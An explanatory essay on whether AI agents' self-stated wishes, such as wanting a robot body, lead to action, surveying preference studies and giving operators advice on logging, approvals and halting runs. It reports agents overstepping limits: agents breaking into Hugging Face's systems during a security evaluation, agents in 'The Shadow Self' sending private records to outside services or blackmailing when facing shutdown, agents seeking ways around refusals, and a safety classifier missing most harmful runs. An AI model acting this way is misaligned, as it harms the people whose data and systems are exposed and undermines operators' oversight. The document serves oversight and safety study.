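Judging from these cases, agents seem to have had larger effects by taking assigned goals too far than by acting on wishes of their own. The Village's emails annoyed or misled strangers, though no agent set out to do that for its own sake. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on an assigned security evaluation broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. No clearly self-generated goal appears to have had a comparable effect on the outside world. For example, openclaw-builder wrote that it wanted a camera, but nothing is known to have come of it.

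Some wishes that agents state as their own have had effects in the outside world. Truth Terminal's goals, which were largely suggested to it, attracted an investor's money and helped to drive up the price of a coin. If the allegations against Google are true, Gemini's talk of a "vessel" contributed to a man's death, though who suggested that goal is disputed. In both cases the model's words had an effect because people believed them, enjoyed them or saw money in them.

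The comparison also ignores how many agents there are of each kind. Suppose a million agents work on assigned goals and a hundred pursue wishes of their own, and one in 10,000 of either kind causes an incident. We would expect 100 incidents from the first group and 0.01 from the second, even though the agents are equally risky. A fair test would compare rates. Researchers could run the same model many times with the same tools, assigning it the goal of getting a robot arm in half of the runs and planting that goal in its memory file as its own wish in the other half. They could then compare how often the agents in each group tried to get past a refusal.

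## How well stated goals predict actions, and what operators should expect

That experiment would show whether agents pursue their own wishes differently from orders. Researchers have already run simpler comparisons between what models say and what they do, mostly with preferences about values, tasks and topics of conversation. Stated preferences predict actions only weakly, and how weakly depends on the model, the incentives and the way the question is asked. Operators should expect most stated wishes to lead to no action, but they should also expect some agents to do things they never said they wanted to do, or would have called wrong if asked.

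### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they want, and revealed preferences, which are what they choose in practice. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model gives in answer to general questions with its decisions in concrete situations.

A model's stated values can be very different from the values its actions reflect. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first came from asking each model to choose between pairs of values, and the second from the actions it chose in a large set of dilemmas. The correlation between the rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Both models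 ranked privacy 14th when asked about it and first when choosing actions. With only 16 values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so the stated rankings were roughly useless for predicting the models' choices.

The result depends a lot on whether a model has to choose one option. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models the same dilemmas, but also let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers about values were neutral. Counting only the firm answers raised the correlation with forced choices in the dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one large Llama model. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas too reduced the correlation to around zero or below for many models, because few firm choices were left to compare.

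An operator who asks an agent "Do you want a body, yes or no?" may get a yes from a model with no real preference. An agent's statement that it wants a body would be more informative if it could just as easily have answered that it depends.

Models aren't very good at predicting their own habits either. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models answered questions about how they typically behave in everyday agent tasks, for example when they can't meet all of a user's constraints. Their answers only partly matched their observed behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models expressed more concern for others and the environment when asked directly than their choices in strategic games suggested. So if an agent says it would never order a robot arm without permission, that is weak evidence that it wouldn't.

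### Choices that cost something

Most of these dilemmas are hypothetical, so the model's choice has no consequences for it. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tried to add consequences. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, 100 times with each of three wordings. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 most often mentioned subjects such as consciousness and understanding. No model's top-ten keyword lists included a body or a robot.

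The researchers then put each model in a virtual building with four rooms of letters to read and answer. One room had letters about the model's stated interests, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. In some sessions the model could move around freely. In others, after four letters, it had to pay 20 coins to enter its preferred room but only 2 to enter the room with criticism. In the rest, also after four letters, it earned 2 coins for entering its preferred room and 20 for entering the room with criticism. Each model had ten sessions under each set of rules.

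| Average letters read, preferred room / criticism room | No coins | Preferred room costs most | Criticism room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 4.6 |

Opus 4 mostly kept to its stated interests, though only narrowly when coins were offered. Sonnet 4 showed a much stronger preference without coins but dropped it when coins were offered. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the oldest model, chose letters about its stated interests 26% of the time without coins, close to the 25% expected by chance, and went mainly to the criticism room when that earned the most coins.

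The coins couldn't buy anything, and nobody told the models why they should save or earn them. Sonnet 4 still gave up its favourite subject for them, which suggests that its preference was weak or that the word "reward" is a strong cue. Some of the models also got stuck in loops, partly because the program dropped older actions from their context. Sonnet 4 sometimes announced that it would visit a different room and then kept reading where it was, even though it could easily have moved.

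Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. Wang and colleagues note that the system cards for several Claude models also report preferences of this kind, but on only five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. Preferences between tasks wouldn't show whether a model also wants a body.

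In their free-time tests, each model could write about anything it liked, and 336 of the 400 essays were contemplative, with memory and attention the most common themes. When the same models had a command line and web access for up to ten turns, again with no task, they did quite different things. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, for example, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Someone who had read only the essays would have wrongly predicted what most of the 20 models did with tools.

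### Coherent preferences and their critics

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the best-known case that models have real values. As *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes the study, they had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes and fitted a score to each outcome. In this kind of analysis, a model chooses outcome i over outcome j when

θ_i + ε_i > θ_j + ε_j

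where θ is an outcome's fixed score and ε is random noise. If one set of scores predicts most of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent. Mazeika and colleagues found a high degree of coherence, which increased with scale, and concluded that value systems emerge in these models in a meaningful sense. They also report cases in which models valued themselves over humans.

Critics question whether one set of scores can describe a model's preferences. Suppose an agent prefers a camera to a robot arm, an arm to a set of wheels, and wheels to a camera. If its scores are fixed, this cycle can only come from noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that even when the prompt and option order are fixed, models' inconsistencies form patterns that noise alone doesn't explain. A model may rank outcomes in several ways and switch between them.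 *LLMs Contain Multitudes* raises a related doubt about whether values measured in one setting stay the same in another, which matters for agents because they rarely work from an empty context.

Tests by Wang and colleagues partly support the original claim. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, even though they had to carry out those choices. For work tasks, the trend largely disappeared once the researchers excluded models that strongly favored whichever option came first, or whichever came second.

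A model can also rank outcomes coherently without being motivated by the ranking. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings for seven models that predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that their entries would compete, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. A model that cared about the outcomes it ranked highly should have written better when one of them was promised. Other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promises.

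| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Promise of a highly ranked outcome v. a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort v. no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer v. "skilled" writer in the prompt | 61.2% |
| Promise of a harmful outcome v. no promise | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and the second shows that the models could write better when told to. But the outcomes were policies and lives saved in various groups, none of which benefited the model. The models may also not have believed in the sponsor. And the result for harmful outcomes suggests that a bad enough consequence can affect a model's work. *Value Leakage* (2026) similarly reports that models' persistence in an agent task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Stated preferences seem to affect effort sometimes,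 but much less reliably than direct instructions do.

### Agents under pressure in ordinary jobs

All of these studies start from something a model states. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 agents in simulated jobs, looking for harmful actions that nobody had requested and that the agent might not have mentioned beforehand. In one scenario, an agent is summarising patient records for an overwhelmed hospital when a nurse says that the next summary is late. The agent can keep working or, without being asked, send the records to an outside service that would process them faster.

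On average, the agents considered the harmful action in 24.8% of the scenarios and took it in 20.9%. They took it most often when it offered a shortcut (26.0%) and less often when they faced shutdown or restrictions (15.8%). They disclosed sensitive data in 41.5% of the scenarios built around it, but blackmail was rare, at 0.3%.

Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 whether the harmful actions were ethical, and it said they were in 3.25% of cases. It chose the harmful action over a harmless one in 13.5% of cases, and took the harmful action in 20% when it was acting as an agent with tools. An operator who had only asked the model whether the actions were ethical would have underestimated how often it took them by a factor of about six.

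These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because every scenario was designed to contain a temptation. Another AI model judged the agents' behavior, though human reviewers agreed with it 95% of the time on whether an agent had taken the harmful action. The agents were also pursuing assigned goals too eagerly, as the Village agents did with their emails, and none of them had adopted a goal such as getting a body. The link between considering an action and taking it does still apply. The agents took about 84% of the harmful actions they considered, so an agent that has a suitable tool and is already reasoning about using it may well go ahead.

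### Does it matter if the wish is role play?

One side of this dispute argues that a model that writes "I want a body" is just continuing a story. On this view, the character has no body to miss, the wish usually ends with the conversation, and an operator who worries about it is taking fiction too seriously. The other side replies that the program executes a tool call no matter which character the model was portraying when it wrote the call. If the character orders a robot arm in the story and the agent has a payment card, the agent will buy a real one.

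There is decent evidence that agents rarely act on such wishes. In the free-time trials, no agent is known to have acted on a wish for a body. The rankings that Zhou and Ackerman measured didn't make models work harder, and Sonnet 4 sometimes didn't walk to the room it had said it would visit.

But this evidence is about how often wishes lead to action and doesn't show that role play is the reason. Role play can change actions quite a lot. In Zhou and Ackerman's tests, calling the model "world-class" improved its writing more than promising it an outcome it preferred. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 different personalities, none of them malicious. It took the harmful action in 25.75% of scenarios as a risk-tolerant agent and 17% as a risk-averse one. With 400 scenarios for each, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

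They also told the agent in some runs that the situation was real and in others that it was a fictional test. It took the harmful action in 21.25% of scenarios when told the situation was real and 18.75% when told it was fictional, a difference small enough to be chance. If an agent acts much the same in both cases, an operator can't count on it to keep its fiction separate from its tool calls.

People may also act on a character's wishes when the model can't, as they did for Truth Terminal. The sceptics are probably right that a wish rarely leads to anything, but their opponents are right that calling it role play doesn't make the exceptions harmless. For an operator, the number of sessions and the agent's access matter more than whether the wish is sincere.

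### An illustrative estimate

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 sessions in which an agent could state a goal of its own. In this invented example, the agent states a goal in 1% of the sessions, researches it in 20% of those, tries to act on it in 10% of the sessions with research, and succeeds in 20% of its attempts.

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.4

The operator would see the agent state 100 goals, research 20 of them and make 2 attempts to act, with an average of 0.4 effects on the outside world. If sessions are independent, the chance of at least one effect is about 33%.

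Since the result is a product, doubling any of the rates doubles it. What matters is how far each one can realistically move.

| Situation | States a goal | Researches it | Attempts something | Succeeds | Expected effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 1% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Open access: a saved payment card and no approvals | 1% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 3.2 |
| More skilled model, same access | 1% | 40% | 10% | 40% | 1.6 |
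| More skilled model with open access | 1% | 40% | 20% | 90% | 7.2 |
| A person approves every outside action and refuses nearly all of these | 1% | 20% | 10% | 1% | 0.02 |
| A persona file that invites the wish | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 12 |

Access mainly changes the chance that an attempt succeeds. Skill affects that too, and probably also how often the agent does research, since Wang and colleagues found that more capable models made more tool calls in their free time. The persona file has the largest effect in this example because the first rate starts so low that it could rise a hundredfold, while the chance of success could rise only fivefold. An operator can therefore lower the risk easily by deleting a line about longing to touch the world from the persona file.

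The estimate is very uncertain. If each of the four rates could be three times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from 0.005 to 32. Errors in independent guesses partly cancel, so a more reasonable range is about 0.04 to 3.6, a factor of nine either way. The attempt rate is especially uncertain, and would be much too low if agents acted on their wishes as readily as Chen and colleagues' agents took shortcuts. But those shortcuts usually needed a single tool call, and getting a robot takes many.

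Real sessions also aren't independent. If an agent saves its goal in a memory file, 50 of the 100 stated goals might come from that one agent, which could go on researching the goal and trying to act on it for weeks. The operator would then usually see no effects and occasionally see several. The estimate also counts all effects equally, although a leaked customer database is much more harmful than an unwanted $240 parcel.

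### What zero cases prove

An operator might want to replace the invented 1% with evidence, but small studies can't provide it. None of the agents in Szeider's 18 runs asked for a new capability. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

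p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If agents asked for a new capability in 15.3% of runs, or about one in seven, a study of 18 runs would still have a 5% chance of finding no such requests. If the true rate were 1%, the study would find none 83% of the time.

| Runs with no cases | Highest rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The first row matters because Szeider ran each of the six models only three times, so someone who uses one of them can rule out very little about it. The real limit for the 30 choices in the AI Village is higher than 9.5%, because the choices weren't independent.

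Wang and colleagues' 400 free-time sessions would be more useful. They sorted the sessions into web research, creative writing, research synthesis, mathematical pictures and "other". A session spent pricing robot arms could be under web research or "other". If somebody read all 400 logs and found no wish for a body, the limit would fall to about 0.7% for this mix of models and this prompt. It would take about 15,000 sessions without an attempt to show that attempts are rarer than the estimated 2 in 10,000.

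A rate of zero also applies only to the conditions researchers tested. Web access or a different persona file could raise it sharply.

### What to log

An operator can trace an agent's stated goal to its source only if the log includes the model version, the sampling settings and the full text sent to the model at every call, including the persona file, memory files, scheduled prompts and search results. The log should also record every tool call with its exact content and result. OpenClaw's audit ledger does not do this.

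The agent shouldn't be able to edit or delete these logs. They will contain private emails and perhaps passwords, so the operator should limit who can read them and how long they are kept. The operator should also check any outside action the agent reports, such as placing an order, against the seller's or bank's records.

The model's reasoning is also worth keeping if the provider makes it available. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude 4.5 considered harmful actions fairly often but had the lowest rate of taking them, 10.7%. Its reasoning would show an operator how often it considered harm, which its actions alone would not, but would make it seem more dangerous than it was if read without the record of its actions.

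### Which actions need approval

An instruction to behave well is a weak safeguard. When Chen and colleagues added a line asking GPT-4.1 to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour, its rate of harmful actions fell only from 20% to 17%. The line seemed to prevent some harmful actions and cause others, though some of those changes would probably have appeared between two runs with the same prompt. A separate safety classifier did worse. Although 20% of runs contained a harmful action, it flagged only 1.5% of all runs as unsafe and correctly flagged only 0.25%.

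Describing an agent's values in its prompt may not do much to make it act on them. When Mahajan and colleagues instructed models to follow their own stated ranking of values, the models' choices often matched the ranking less well than without the instruction. Specific instructions are probably better than general ones, but the software running the agent should enforce anything important.

| Action | Sensible default |
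|---|---|
| Searching the web and reading public pages | Allow and log |
| Writing ordinary notes | Allow, and keep old versions |
| Changing the persona file, scheduled prompts or its own permissions | Require approval |
| Emailing strangers, posting publicly or opening accounts | Require approval |
| Spending money or hiring a person | Require approval, with a low limit set on the card itself |
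| Sending private data to an outside service | Block, with exceptions for named services |
| Connecting to or moving a physical device | Require approval, with an off switch that the agent can't control |

The person approving an action should see exactly what will happen, including the recipient, the price and the full message, not just the agent's summary. Approval requests also have to be few enough to read. An operator who gets 200 a day will soon approve them all, and would do better to allow more harmless actions automatically.

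None of this protects people the agent persuades to act for it. An operator whose agent talks with the public also needs someone to review conversations where the agent asks users for money, secrecy or physical help.

### Reviewing memory and persona files

An agent that runs every day probably needs a weekly review of its files, and one with a payment card needs more frequent reviews. The quickest method is to compare each file with last week's version and look for new wishes, new tasks that nobody assigned and changes in wording that turn a question into a task.

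If a line in the persona file seems to have caused a new wish, the operator can run 50 copies of the agent with the line and 50 without it, all without outside access. If 12 copies with the line state the wish and only 1 without it does, the line is very likely the main cause, and the operator can decide whether to keep it.

She should save a copy of the original file as evidence before removing anything. If the wish has no practical use, she can delete it from the working files or mark it as an unapproved idea. Leaving it as an open task is the worst choice, because the agent may try to finish it.

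### When to stop a run

The operator should pause the run if the agent looks for a way around a refusal, for example by trying a second shop after she has blocked an order at the first. She should also pause it if the agent tries to change its permissions or logs, contacts outsiders without approval, sends out private data, or keeps acting on a false belief after she has corrected it. A stated wish or a search for robot arms isn't a good reason to stop an agent. If a user seems to be in danger, a person should take over the conversation immediately.

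Closing the chat window may not stop the agent. If it has scheduled wake-ups, it will start again, and closing the window won't cancel orders it has placed or recall emails it has sent. The operator should first revoke the agent's passwords, keys and payment card, then turn off the scheduled wake-ups and end the running session. After that, she can save the logs and files, cancel any open orders and tell anyone affected. Before restarting the agent, she should clear its files of whatever set off the problem, or the next session will start with the same material.

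### How to answer a stated wish

When an agent states a wish, an enthusiastic reply or a long discussion of its feelings is likely to produce more such statements. Ignoring the wish has drawbacks too, since it may stay in the agent's memory and may contain a useful request. For example, an agent that writes that it wants a camera may need to check whether a door is closed as part of its job.

A short, factual answer avoids both problems. The operator could write: "I've noted that you'd like a camera. You don't have permission to get one. Is there anything in your current task that you can't do without it?" If the agent names a real need, she can consider it like any other equipment request. Otherwise, she can give the agent its next piece of work. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that this may help more than arguing about whether an AI can want things.

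An operator shouldn't promise the agent a body she doesn't intend to provide, because the agent may store the promise in memory as an open task. Telling the agent never to mention its wishes is also a mistake, because it might still act on them and she would lose her easiest source of warning.

She can answer without deciding whether the agent has feelings. Tagliabue and Dung designed their rooms as a possible way to measure the welfare of AI systems, and they are still unsure whether the rooms do so. Recording a wish and answering it politely takes very little effort, and it is reasonable to do both in case the question turns out to matter.
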